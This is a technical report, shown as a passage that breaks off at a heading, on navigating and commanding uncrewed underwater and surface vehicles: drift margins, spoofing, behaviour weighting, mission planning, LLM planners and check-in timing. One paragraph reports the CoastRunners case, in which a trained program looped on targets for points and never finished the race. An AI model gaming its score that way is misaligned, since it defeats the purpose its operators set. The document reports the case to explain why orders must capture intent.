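Acoustic beacons provide the most precise corrections to a vehicle's estimated position. In a long-baseline system, the vehicle measures how long sound takes to travel between itself and several beacons at known positions on the seabed. Each travel time gives a distance, and three distances fix the position. Ultra-short-baseline systems use one small array of receivers, usually under a ship, to measure both distance and direction. In tests described in *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021), acoustic help typically kept the position estimates of three vehicles without Doppler logs within about 10 metres of their true positions. In one mission, their unaided estimates drifted by up to 45, 120 and 210 metres.

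Beacons cover only a few kilometres, and someone has to lay and survey them. An error in the assumed speed of sound also causes a distance error that grows with range (assuming a speed 5 metres per second too high puts a 10 km distance out by about 33 metres). For longer routes, *Optimal Anchor Deployment and Topology Design for Large-Scale AUV Navigation* (2025) considers placing beacons in clusters along the route, with the vehicle's position error growing between clusters. A second vehicle with a more accurate position estimate can also act as a moving beacon.

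Terrain matching uses a chart instead of beacons. The software keeps many guesses at the vehicle's position and moves each one according to the measured speed and heading. It then compares the measured water depth with the charted depth at each guess, drops the guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well. Salavasidis and colleagues also had the software estimate the current. In a test on recorded data from the Southern Ocean, using a chart with 50-metre squares, this method kept the error to a few hundred metres, compared with about 40 km when using propeller speed alone.

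The method fails over flat seabed, where every guess at the position fits equally well. If two valleys look alike, it can also settle on the wrong one and report a false position with high confidence. The method also depends on accurate charts. The team's software still worked with a chart coarsened to 400-metre squares, but that chart was a thinned version of a good survey. In remote oceans, mapmakers have filled large areas by interpolating between sparse soundings. In the Arctic simulation, heavier distortion of the chart made the software lose track over such areas, so the team planned a new route over better-surveyed and more varied terrain.

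A vehicle can also build its own map and correct its estimated position when it returns to a place it has already seen. This takes a lot of computing power, and cameras work poorly in murky water and over featureless mud.

A satellite fix at the surface is the simplest way to correct accumulated position error, and it reduces the error to a few metres. But surfacing takes time and energy and makes the vehicle easier to detect, and it is impossible under ice. In deep water, error also builds up again on the way down, and an hour's descent through an unmeasured current of 0.1 metres a second adds 360 metres.

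### What drift does to a geographic limit

Without any correction, the position error in the ten-day example grows as follows (distances in nautical miles).

| Drift | On arrival (240 miles) | End of survey (720 miles) | Back at launch point (960 miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 90 m | 270 m | 360 m |
| 0.1% | 440 m | 1.3 km | 1.8 km |
| 0.5% | 2.2 km | 6.7 km | 8.9 km |
| 5% | 22 km | 67 km | 89 km |

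Suppose the commander forbids the vehicle to leave the survey area, a square a little over 13 km on a side. To be certain of staying inside, the vehicle must keep at least as far from the boundary as the size of its position error. With 0.1 per cent drift, it can use 87 per cent of the square on arrival and 64 per cent by the end of the survey. With 0.5 per cent drift, it can use 44 per cent on arrival and none by the end, when the error has grown to half the width of the square.

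A forbidden zone has to grow by the vehicle's possible position error. With cheap sensors, that error could be 5 per cent of the distance travelled, or 12 nautical miles after a 240-mile trip. Countries may claim territorial waters out to 12 nautical miles from the coast, so a vehicle that estimates it is just outside foreign waters could actually be at the shoreline.

The table overstates the error somewhat, because parallel survey lines run in opposite directions and cancel part of it. But published drift rates usually describe a typical mission, and planners need a margin that also covers bad ones. If the errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in all directions, the vehicle will be further off than its root-mean-square error 37 per cent of the time, and further off than twice that error about 2 per cent of the time. A sensible margin is therefore at least

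margin = 2 × drift rate × distance since the last fix + room to turn + chart error

For a root-mean-square drift of 0.5 per cent, the first term alone is 4.4 km on arrival. More frequent position fixes reduce this error. At 4 knots the vehicle covers 178 km a day, so one fix a day keeps the term to 1.8 km or less. The drift rate should also come from missions like the planned one, since the Autosub's ranged from 0.27 to 2.1 per cent with the same sensors.

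The software can also calculate the uncertainty in the vessel's position and widen the margin as time passes. This protects against ordinary drift, but not against an undetected sensor fault or a high-confidence match to the wrong seabed valley.

### Surface vessels without satellites

A boat on the surface normally has a satellite position accurate to a few metres, so it needs only a small margin for error. An enemy can remove that accuracy by jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals, or spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, on a single day in March 2026 Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than a thousand commercial vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. Marine Technology News' *UTEC Deploys Hybrid Acoustic-Inertial Positioning System for Offshore Construction* (2026) reports that in the worst cases,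 offshore operators may have to keep vessels at anchor until they have another way to fix their position.

Jamming is easy to notice because the position disappears. Ocean News' *All Eyes on the Water* describes a subtler attack, the "carry-off", in which the false position starts out correct and then moves away too slowly to set off an alarm. The autopilot corrects for a drift that doesn't exist and steers the boat off its route. A crewless boat has no one aboard to notice that the coastline doesn't match the reported position. The same attack on a surfaced underwater vehicle would give it a false starting point for its next dive.

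The main defence against false satellite signals is to compare the satellite position with inertial sensors, which outside signals can't affect. How well this works depends on the accuracy of those sensors. If the false position slides by half a metre a second, the boat is 1.8 km off after an hour. An inertial system that drifts by 100 metres an hour would show the mismatch within minutes, but one that drifts by 2 km an hour would not.

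Inertial sensors can also take over when a surface vessel loses satellite positioning, and in shallow water the vessel can use the seabed as a reference, as underwater vessels do. Marine Technology News' *UTEC, Sonardyne Tackle GNSS Disruption in Middle East Pipelay Projects* (2026) describes barges and tugs that will navigate with inertial sensors, Doppler logs and seabed beacons while laying more than 150 km of pipeline in under 50 metres of water. The barges have crews, but the equipment would suit a crewless boat in the same water.

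Near a coast, a boat can find its position by comparing live radar images with stored maps. In a British defence ministry trial in the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the mainland, software from the company Voyant located a crewless Kraken K3 Scout boat this way, without satellites. The software uses the same kind of guess-and-discard method as terrain matching and also estimates the uncertainty in its results. *Voyant Successfully Demonstrates GNSS-denied Navigation for UK MoD* (Naval News, 2026), a reprint of the company's press release, gives no accuracy figure.

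Far from land there is little to match. *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył* (Łysoń, 2026) notes that over the open ocean, an aerial drone's camera sees mostly waves, which constantly move and change shape. A boat's camera sits much lower and has the same problem. In deep water the Doppler log can't reach the bottom, so the boat has to rely on its inertial system and whatever speed it can measure through the water. Navies are starting to buy inertial systems in response. Shephard's *Fleet-wide USV agreement highlights growing demand for resilient navigation* reports that in October 2026 the French company Exail announced that an unnamed navy had ordered inertial systems for its entire fleet of crewless surface vessels.

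## Putting the commander's intent into the vehicle before launch

Military orders usually list tasks and state the commander's intent, which explains what the operation is for. If the tasks stop making sense, a submarine crew can use the intent to work out a better plan. An uncrewed vehicle's software can apply only what people have already turned into numbers, conditions and rules, so people have to do most of the interpreting before launch.

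### From waypoints to behaviours

The simplest mission plan is a list of waypoints, positions for the vehicle to pass through, each with a depth and perhaps a speed. Early missions contained little else, according to *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010). Operators could not step in once the vehicle had dived, so they made its route as predictable as possible and looked at the data after recovery. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) still described vessels that could carry out predetermined missions but not adapt them.

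People can check a waypoint list on a chart, but conditions at sea may differ from the chart. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha et al., 2026) notes that routes planned before launch often become outdated or impossible partway through a mission. The usual remedy is a second layer of software that adjusts the next stretch of the path to what the sensors detect.

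MOOS-IvP, free software funded by the US Office of Naval Research, puts the commander's intent into the vehicle as behaviours. A behaviour is a small module that handles one part of the job, such as following waypoints, holding a depth, keeping clear of an obstacle or coming up periodically for a satellite fix. MOOS carries messages between the programs on board, and the IvP Helm decides on the heading, speed and depth.

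Each behaviour has conditions that switch it on and off. A training mission in Benjamin's MIT lecture *Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors* (2026) has two waypoint behaviours and a variable called RETURN, which starts as false. The survey behaviour runs while RETURN is false. When it finishes, it sets RETURN to true, which switches on the second behaviour and sends the vehicle back to its starting point.

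Several behaviours can be active at once. Between one and four times a second, each active behaviour gives a score to the possible combinations of heading, speed and depth, and a solver picks the combination with the highest weighted sum:

x* = arg max Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here x is one combination, fᵢ(x) is the score that behaviour i gives it, and wᵢ is that behaviour's weight. The helm approximates each scoring function with flat or sloping pieces, so the solver can rule out whole groups of combinations without checking each one. The calculation can run on cheap hardware. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) describes surface vessels that ran it four times a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer about the size of a bank card.

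### A rock near the survey line

Suppose a vehicle is following a survey line due east (heading 090) and there is a rock 200 metres away on a bearing of 085, slightly to the left. The "stay on track" behaviour gives 100 points to heading 090 and 2 fewer for each degree to either side. The "avoid obstacle" behaviour gives 2 points for each metre between the rock and the vehicle's path, up to 100 at 50 metres. That distance is 200 metres times the sine of the angle between the heading and the rock's bearing. The track behaviour has a weight of 1, and the last two columns compare two weights for avoidance.

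| Heading | Track score | Distance from rock | Avoidance score | Total, avoidance weight 2 | Total, avoidance weight 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 070 | 60 | 52 m | 100 | 260 | 85 |
| 080 | 80 | 17 m | 35 | 150 | 89 |
| 090 | 100 | 17 m | 35 | 170 | 109 |
| 100 | 80 | 52 m | 100 | 280 | 105 |
| 110 | 60 | 85 m | 100 | 260 | 85 |

With a weight of 2 on avoidance, the vehicle turns to a heading of 100 degrees and passes the rock at 52 metres. With a weight of 0.25, it holds its course and passes at 17 metres. In real missions the avoidance weight usually depends on distance, so a distant rock hardly affects the route and a close one largely determines it. Whoever sets the weights decides how much risk to the vehicle to accept to keep a survey line straight.

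Simpler methods of settling the conflict do worse. If the most urgent behaviour, here avoidance, took full control, it would score headings 070, 100 and 110 equally, and the vehicle might turn the wrong way round the rock. Averaging is worse still, because averaging a left turn and a right turn around a rock dead ahead steers the vehicle straight into it.

The detour also takes the vehicle about 34 metres off its line, which may leave a strip of seabed that the sonar never covers. Neither behaviour has a score for coverage. A person who knew the job was to find everything on the seabed would go back for the strip, but this vehicle will go back only if someone has written a rule about gaps.

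### Dropping tasks when the battery runs short

Behaviours control what the vehicle does over the next few seconds, but planning the next few days requires software that works with goals and can reorder or drop them.

Suppose the vehicle in the ten-day example has a battery good for 1,200 nautical miles at 4 knots. The planned 960 miles would leave 20 per cent in reserve. The commander has divided the 480 miles of survey lines into three areas and given each a value:

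| Area | Survey lines | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 miles | 7 |
| B | 160 miles | 5 |
| C | 120 miles | 3 |

With a steady one-knot current against it, the vehicle uses 27 per cent of its battery on the outward trip instead of 20. Keeping 20 per cent for the trip home and 20 per cent in reserve leaves enough for 400 miles of survey lines. A vehicle with only a waypoint list would run all 480 miles and get home with 13 per cent left. Planning software would choose the combination of areas with the highest total value that fits within 400 miles, A and B, and use the last 40 miles on part of C.

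*Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) treats mission planning as two classic problems combined. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable tasks that fit a budget, and the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through them. The number of possible plans grows so fast with the number of tasks that the software looks for a good plan instead of the best one. It can then repeat the calculation as conditions change. In one run in *A Novel Versatile Architecture for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle's Motion Planning* (2016), the software re-planned the vehicle's whole route seven times.

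That architecture rates a mission higher when less time is left at the end. This suits a laboratory comparison, but a commander who wants the vehicle back would have to subtract the reserve from the available time first.

The values can also lead the software to skip the area that the commander cares about most. If the current had been 1.8 knots, the vehicle would have had enough battery for only 280 miles of survey. Areas B and C together need exactly 280 miles and are worth 8, while Area A alone is worth 7, so the software would survey B and C and skip A. Each value looks reasonable, and the error appears only when less battery is available for the survey. A strict ranking (do A first, then as much of B as possible) prevents it.

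### Two computers and shared standards

Many vehicles keep steering and decision-making on separate computers. The manufacturer's main computer controls the fins and propeller and estimates the vehicle's position. A second computer in the payload section runs autonomy software such as MOOS-IvP, which receives the vehicle's position, heading and speed and sends back commands for heading, speed and depth. Benjamin and colleagues call this arrangement the backseat driver, and it let them run the same software on several makes of underwater vehicle, on robotic kayaks and on two larger NATO surface boats.

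Connecting a boat's own systems to outside autonomy software adds a new way for things to go wrong. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one crewless boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a crewless boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the two sets of software. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment.

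Standards are meant to make such connections routine. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) is a set of rules for making one contractor's autonomy software work with other contractors' vehicles and payloads. STANAG 4817, a NATO standard, is meant to let one control station direct uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles from different countries. The need was already clear in 2005, when the National Research Council reported that the Navy's own programme office described its underwater vehicles as separate, "stovepiped" systems. In 2022 the work still lagged behind the hardware. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (Moldafsky and Fish, 2022) quotes Navy officials who said that the software had not been as high a priority as getting prototype vehicles into service. The Navy had budgeted $293 million for the digital infrastructure, which a senior official expected to cost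 billions.

A standard of this kind defines the form and meaning of a message. It can ensure that both computers read a speed of 2.0 as metres per second, but it cannot prevent someone from ordering the wrong speed.

### The ten-day mission as written orders

A mission plan for the ten-day example might open with its purpose: "Find out whether anyone has placed an object more than two metres long near the cable since last year's survey. A complete picture of Area A is worth more than a partial picture of all three." The orders would follow, each tied to something the software can measure.

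| Order | What the software checks |
| --- | --- |
| Survey Area A, then B, then C, and bring the recordings home | Lines completed, battery and hours left |
| Stay in the survey square plus 3 km on every side, or in a 10 km corridor to and from it | Estimated position at least 2 km inside the edge |
| Never come within 14 nautical miles of a foreign coast | Estimated position against the chart |
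| Never go below 300 metres or within 10 metres of the seabed | Pressure sensor and echo sounder |
| Never touch or release anything | Locks on the payload, set before launch |
| Come up for a satellite fix once a day | Hours since the last fix |
| Get home with 20 per cent of the battery | Leave the survey when 40 per cent is left |
| Be home by the end of day ten | Leave the survey by hour 180 |
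| Give up and go home if the sonar records nothing for six hours or there is no fix for two days | Size of the sonar files, hours since the last fix |

The 2 km margin covers twice a 0.5 per cent drift over a day's travel, with a little room to turn. The "never" lines override everything else, so the vehicle abandons a survey line that would take it too close to the coast. Later sections cover breakdowns and the daily surfacing, which is also a chance to receive new orders.

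The purpose can guide a crew in situations that the table does not cover. Suppose the vehicle finishes Area A and its sonar software has marked a three-metre object beside the cable. The orders send it on to Area B. A crew that had read the purpose would first look again from a different angle, because one blurred image is not enough to tell whether someone put the object there. Planners can add a rule for this case, such as "if the software reports an object longer than two metres in Area A, run two more lines across it", but they can write rules only for cases they have thought of.

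### Vehicles that did what the orders said

One wrong setting can make a vehicle depart from its commander's intent. In the 2010 version of MOOS-IvP, the "repeat" setting for a list of waypoints counts only the extra circuits, so a vehicle set to repeat three times completes four. In the ten-day example, one unintended repetition would add five days. In Benjamin's training mission, typing "false" instead of "true" in the line that ends the survey would leave the file valid, but the vehicle would finish its survey and never receive the order to return.

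The name of a function can also mislead. MOOS-IvP has a behaviour called OpRegion that takes a boundary, a depth limit and a time limit. In the 2010 version, it only monitored these limits, and a violation could trigger an all-stop command, though users might expect it to steer the vehicle away from the boundary. A stopped vehicle drifts with the current, perhaps further out. To make the vehicle turn back, users have to add a behaviour that scores headings.

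In a modem trial off La Spezia, one vehicle ordered the other to the depth that should have given the best acoustic link, but at short range far fewer packets got through than before. The order gave only a depth, although its purpose was a better link. A rule to compare packet counts and return to the earlier depth if they fell would have come closer to that purpose.

Software that learns from a score can miss the purpose more completely. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

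People leave many goals out of an order because they seem too obvious to mention. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) deals with this by separating explicit goals from implicit ones. The explicit goal for its team of vessels is to rescue as many swimmers as possible, and an automated search develops the behaviour for that. The implicit goals are to avoid collisions and stay inside the operating area. The developers prescribed the behaviours for those because a score that counted only rescues would not penalise collisions.

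### Testing the plan and the software

Simulation is the cheapest way to find such errors. Users of MOOS-IvP run a mission on a simulated vehicle to check that the weights and settings have the effect they expect. By 2010 the software itself had run for several thousand hours in simulation and several hundred in the water. The US Navy planned its Rapid Autonomy Integration Lab to test contractors' software on simulated vessels before putting it on real ones. But simulators contain only the problems that someone has built into them, and the simulator for the La Spezia trial was far too optimistic.

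Mathematical proof can cover more cases than any number of trial runs. A vehicle at Britain's National Oceanography Centre has a component called the Last Response Engine, which sits between the operator's instructions and the autopilot and enforces safety rules. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how engineers wrote a formal model of the vehicle's software and verified it with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The guarantee extends to the real vehicle only as far as the model matches it.

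In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that military programmes should write down "negative requirements", things a system must never do. A separate program would enforce them, so that engineers could update the mission software without changing the limits, and testers would rerun the same scenarios after every update. Fasano and Silva did not build this design. It is a sensible way to handle the "never" lines in the ten-day plan, although the enforcing program would have to rely on the same drifting position estimate as the mission software.

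### Language models and knowledge graphs

Language models could remove much of the programming by letting people describe a mission in ordinary words. In *Word2Wave*, Chen, Blow and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to turn speech or text into seven commands, such as moving, circling or running parallel lines. The software draws the mission on a map for the operator to confirm before it is loaded into the vehicle. The team ran such missions underwater on a NemoSens, a small commercial AUV. In a study with 15 people, programming a mission this way took less than a tenth as long as with the usual interface.

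The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely a translation resembles the correct text, but one wrong digit in a bearing would hardly lower that score and could ruin a mission. If an order doesn't mention speed, the software uses 1 metre a second, and if it doesn't mention depth, the software keeps the previous one. On a flat map, the operator would see a wrong turn at once but could more easily miss a wrong depth.

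Most of the other work has stayed in simulation. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (Ud Din, Akram and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write plans for a surface vessel and revise them using feedback from the vessel's controllers. In *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), two robotics experts graded plans from several models, all of which did relatively well on simple single-vehicle missions. *UnderwaterVLA* (2025), which uses a model that combines images, language and control, leaves full-scale trials in the open ocean to future work.

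Studies have repeatedly found that language models need a reliable list of facts about the vehicle. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a simulated vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes (metal blocks that protect it from corrosion). The vehicle had no mechanical arm, so it could do only the inspection. Each model answered five times with a list of what each type of mission requires and five times without it.

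| Model | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Without the list, the models sometimes declared the whole mission possible even though the vehicle had no arm. When the vehicle did have an arm, however, Llama3 was right in all five runs without the list and in only three of five with it. GPT-OSS, the best of the three models, produced an anode-testing plan that would have succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, though all its inspection plans would have worked. Five runs per case is a small sample, but wrongly declaring a mission possible is dangerous when the vehicle will be out of contact by the time the missing arm becomes apparent.

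Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions*, stored similar facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The graph recorded each vehicle's sensors and possible actions, and a separate list set out which objects a vehicle could touch or collect. A language model with access to both validated every mission correctly for two simulated vehicles, but it invented facts when the team removed them. Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, point out that a language model also can't judge how long a thruster command should run or whether the vehicle will drift into an obstacle. In their design, the language model chooses the action and a learned model of the vehicle's motion calculates how long it should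 last.

Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's undersea research centre in La Spezia, argue in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* that language models should not control vehicles for now. They think the best near-term use is helping operators work out from logs and alarms what went wrong on a mission. A model could also compare the few feasible changes to a plan, but the operator and conventional planning tools would make the final choice. The three base these views on experience of sea trials and report no experiment.

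The models in these tests were small or already old, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer planning mistakes. That helps most before launch, when operators have an internet connection and time to check the plan. A submerged vehicle can use only a model that fits on its own computer. Grimaldi and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's online service, which their vehicles could not have reached from the seabed. Ellis and colleagues ran all their models on a laptop, so their error rates are a better guide to how well a model on board a vehicle would plan.

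## Check-ins, surfacing and rendezvous

People can change a vehicle's orders after launch only when it makes contact, so most mission plans include check-in windows, agreed times when the vehicle surfaces and tries to call. Between windows, people ashore cannot stop the vehicle or find out where it is. They have to wait for it to call, though it can surface early if its orders include a reason to, such as its sonar detecting a large object beside the cable.

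### What happens at a check-in

Ocean gliders have surfaced periodically to check in since the 1990s. The University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's *SGX documentation* (2024), the manual for the Seaglider, describes about three surfacings a day in weak currents and eight in strong ones. The glider rises by pumping oil from inside its hull into an external bladder, which makes it bigger without making it heavier. Lifting the antenna clear of the water takes about 150 cubic centimetres of extra volume, 0.2 per cent of the glider's size. The glider also tips its nose down to help. Satellite navigation and the satellite phone share the antenna, so the glider must switch between them.

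A log from Rutgers (2025), an American university that operates gliders, records one call almost minute by minute. On 23 March 2025 a glider called ru44 surfaced in the central Philippines because nothing in its mission was giving it a command at that moment. The check-in went like this:

1. The glider took a position fix. It rejected one reading and 50 seconds later accepted another, 2.2 km away.
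2. It dialled the shore over the Iridium satellite network and got through.
3. It reported its position, battery voltage, leak-sensor readings and the air pressure inside its hull. Then it sent four data files, 24 kilobytes in all, in a little over three minutes.
4. It listed the commands it would accept, which included resuming the mission, ending it, staying up for five more minutes and reloading the mission files.
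5. It started a five-minute countdown to its next dive.

If nobody ashore types anything before the countdown ends, the glider dives and carries on. The transfer ran at about 1 kbit/s, no faster than an acoustic modem, so a vehicle that has to deliver sonar images needs a faster radio link or must bring them home.

The log also shows how an order can get lost. Near the end, the shore sent the code for "resume", but a stray carriage return arrived first. The glider reported receiving the wrong character and discarded the characters queued behind it, apparently including the resume code. The loss hardly mattered, because the countdown would send the glider down within minutes anyway. But an order to end the mission could be lost in the same way, so the vehicle should repeat each order back, and the shore should resend the order until the vehicle does.

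The confirmation can also get lost, leaving operators on shore unsure whether the vehicle has turned for home. They can safely send "come home" twice, but sending "add two survey lines" twice adds four lines unless each order has a number that lets the vehicle recognise the repeat.

No one has to be at a computer when a Seaglider calls in. According to the Seaglider's *Basestation User Guide*, the pilot edits files on a computer ashore, and the glider collects them when it logs in. One file sets the dive angle, speed and maximum depth, another lists the waypoints, and a third sets when the instruments take samples.

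Designers of military vehicles try to expose less of the vehicle when it surfaces. The War Zone's *Navy Submarine Just Tested A Torpedo Tube-Recovered Drone* describes a mast at the tail of the REMUS 600 that lets it use radio and satellite links while it runs close to the surface. A large vehicle also has to listen for ships overhead before it comes up, as submarine crews do.

Crewed submarines are the naval precedent for operating with little communication. A shore station broadcasts messages at set times, repeats them and numbers them in sequence, so a crew can tell from one transmission whether it has missed an earlier one. A recall could reach an uncrewed vehicle the same way, though the shore station would get no confirmation.

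### How long a recall takes

Suppose the shore decides at a random moment to call the vehicle home. If there is a window every T hours, the next one is T/2 hours away on average. If each window succeeds with probability p, the call fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it gets through, and each failure costs another T hours. The average wait is

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

If a vehicle has one contact window a day and an 80 per cent chance of making contact in each, a recall takes 18 hours on average to get through, made up of 12 hours waiting for the next window and 6 hours added by missed contacts. A vehicle moving at 4 knots covers 72 nautical miles in that time. One recall in five takes more than a day to get through, and one in 25 takes more than two.

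More frequent windows shorten the wait but leave the vehicle exposed for longer. The table assumes 15 minutes at the surface each time.

| Time between windows | Chance of contact | Average wait | Distance covered at 4 knots | Share of time exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 80% | 4.5 hours | 18 nautical miles | 4% |
| 24 hours | 95% | 13 hours | 53 nautical miles | 1% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 18 hours | 72 nautical miles | 1% |
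| 24 hours | 50% | 36 hours | 144 nautical miles | 1% |
| 250 hours | 80% | 188 hours | 750 nautical miles | 0.1% |

The last row roughly matches Anduril's goal of 1,000 nautical miles without surfacing, at a speed of 4 knots. Fletcher reports that the Pentagon's CAMP competition also asked for a vehicle that can stay underwater for long periods, so its buyers presumably accept such waits.

Even a one per cent exposure adds up over repeated check-ins. If a patrol aircraft passes over at one random moment each day and would spot any raised mast, it has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the vehicle at least once in ten days of daily check-ins. With check-ins every six hours, the chance is 35 per cent. A fixed timetable makes the vehicle easier to detect, so the plan can vary the check-in times as long as the shore has the same list.

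Retrying soon after a failed call shortens the wait with fewer extra surfacings than adding more windows. If the vehicle surfaces again two hours after a failed call instead of waiting a day, the average wait falls from 18 hours to 12.5, and the vehicle makes about one extra surfacing every four days. Dialing several times within one window also helps. The counters on ru44 showed 507 dials and 303 calls, which suggests that about three dials in five got through. At that rate, three dials would make contact 94 per cent of the time.

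All these figures assume that each attempt is independent of the last, which is often untrue at sea. Waves that wash over the antenna for two days will block the second attempt as well as the first, so long waits are more common than the formula predicts.

The vehicle also has to travel home. In the ten-day example, a vehicle in the middle of its survey is 60 hours from its launch point, and it would return an average of 78 hours after the decision to recall it.

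### When the call does not come

A vehicle can't determine whether a call failed because of a fault in its own antenna, the satellite network or the computer ashore. According to the Seaglider manual *Piloting Parameters*, after a set number of failed attempts the glider switches to a second phone number at its next surfacing. It switches back to the first after a successful call on the second.

The mission plan has to state how many missed check-in windows to accept and what the vehicle should do after that. A research glider can stay at the surface and keep calling, since the worst likely outcome is that a fishing boat picks it up. A naval vehicle near a hostile coast would give itself away by doing this. Turning for home after a single miss is also a poor rule for a naval vehicle, because an enemy could then end every mission in the area by jamming the satellite phone for 15 minutes. Continuing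 the mission for a day or two, with extra attempts to make contact, is harder to exploit.

The ten-day plan sends the vehicle home if it gets no position fix for two days. The plan also needs a rule for missed calls, because the vehicle can receive navigation signals even when its phone is broken.

Operators on shore have to judge how likely it is that a silent vehicle has been lost. Suppose a healthy vehicle makes contact at 80 per cent of its daily windows and has a 1 per cent chance of being lost on any given day. The probability that it has been lost then depends on how many windows in a row it has missed and how reliable its calls normally are.

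| Windows missed in a row | Probability of loss if calls normally succeed 80% of the time | Probability of loss if calls normally succeed 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 23% | 81% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |

After one missed check-in, it is sensible to check the equipment ashore and wait. After two, operators using the more reliable link should already be sending someone to look, but with the less reliable link the vehicle is probably still fine. A reliable link therefore makes missed check-ins stronger evidence of a problem, as well as shortening recalls.

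Navies have the same difficulty with crewed submarines. USS Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968, when nobody expected to hear from it before it reached port. The US Navy raised the alarm five days later, when the submarine failed to arrive.

Operators who learn of a fault may still not recover the vehicle. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that when Iran announced the capture of the Dive-LD, the Pentagon said the vehicle had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. The Americans had not retrieved it in that time.

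### Relays at the surface

A relay lets the vehicle communicate without surfacing. It has a radio or satellite antenna above the water and an acoustic modem below, and it passes messages between them. It can be a moored buoy, a small uncrewed boat or a wave glider, a float pulled along by underwater fins that are driven by the motion of the waves.

The number of relays a job needs depends on the modem's range. A modem that is reliable out to 5.5 km covers 95 square kilometres, so a single relay in the middle of the ten-day survey square would cover just over half of it. Because the vehicle crosses the square on long parallel lines, it would still pass within range on most of them, about once every 1.8 hours, but it would be out of reach for about 11 hours at each edge of the square. Four relays would cover the whole square.

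However, someone has to deliver the relays, and in the example the survey area is 444 km from the launch point. The relays are also in plain view. Anyone who finds one can infer that something is probably working within a few kilometres, and the positions of all four practically outline the survey area.

### Coded commands to a submerged vehicle

A command to return or change search pattern takes very few bits if the sender and the vehicle share a codebook. Abdullah and colleagues designed a small vehicle called NemeSys around this idea. It weighs 13.9 kg, costs less than $3,000 and is meant to receive commands from a surface station or buoy through the magnetoelectric antenna described earlier.

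Each command starts with a 4-bit number for the type of movement. The published list has eight types (straight line, square, parallel lines, circle, spiral, helix, hover and "box orbit"), and 4 bits leave room for eight more. Up to six settings follow, such as speed, depth and radius, at 8 bits each. That makes 52 bits, which the software pads to 56. Another 16 bits let the receiver correct any two wrong bits, and markers around the message bring the total to 100.

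The error correction is worth the 16 extra bits. If one bit in a hundred arrives wrong, a 72-bit message that can correct two errors gets through intact 96 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the bare 56 bits. If one bit in twenty arrives wrong, even the protected message gets through only 30 per cent of the time, so the sender usually has to repeat it.

Eight bits allow 256 values, so a heading can be set in steps of 1.4 degrees, which is precise enough for a pattern a few hundred metres across. None of the eight published commands includes a destination, though one of the spare numbers could mean "come home". The packet also has no field to authenticate the sender, so anyone in range who learned the format could redirect the vehicle. A navy would have to add an authentication code, perhaps another 32 bits.

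In simulation, the software switched tasks quickly. The simulated vehicle widened its search of a shipwreck, changed from a helix to a square around a wellhead, and changed its patrol around an underwater data centre. Decoding took 0.027 milliseconds. The paper reports a total delay of under 50 milliseconds, but that is an average per waypoint, and planning a circle with 36 waypoints took up to 1.62 seconds on a desktop-class processor. Both delays are short compared with waiting hours for a check-in.

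The physical tests showed that the vehicle could carry out commands, but not that it could receive them through water. In a laboratory tank, it changed depth four times on command and held each depth to within 3 cm, but the team sent the commands through the vehicle's own software network. In freshwater springs 1 to 15 metres deep, the vehicle ran scripts stored on board in place of outside commands.

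The antenna's range is the other limitation. Even if it carried data over the full 730 metres at which Talebi and colleagues detected its signal, one buoy would cover 1.7 square kilometres, and the ten-day survey square would need more than a hundred buoys. The code would work just as well if sent by sound, and a modem that sends 100 bits a second could send a command in one second.

### Meeting at an agreed place

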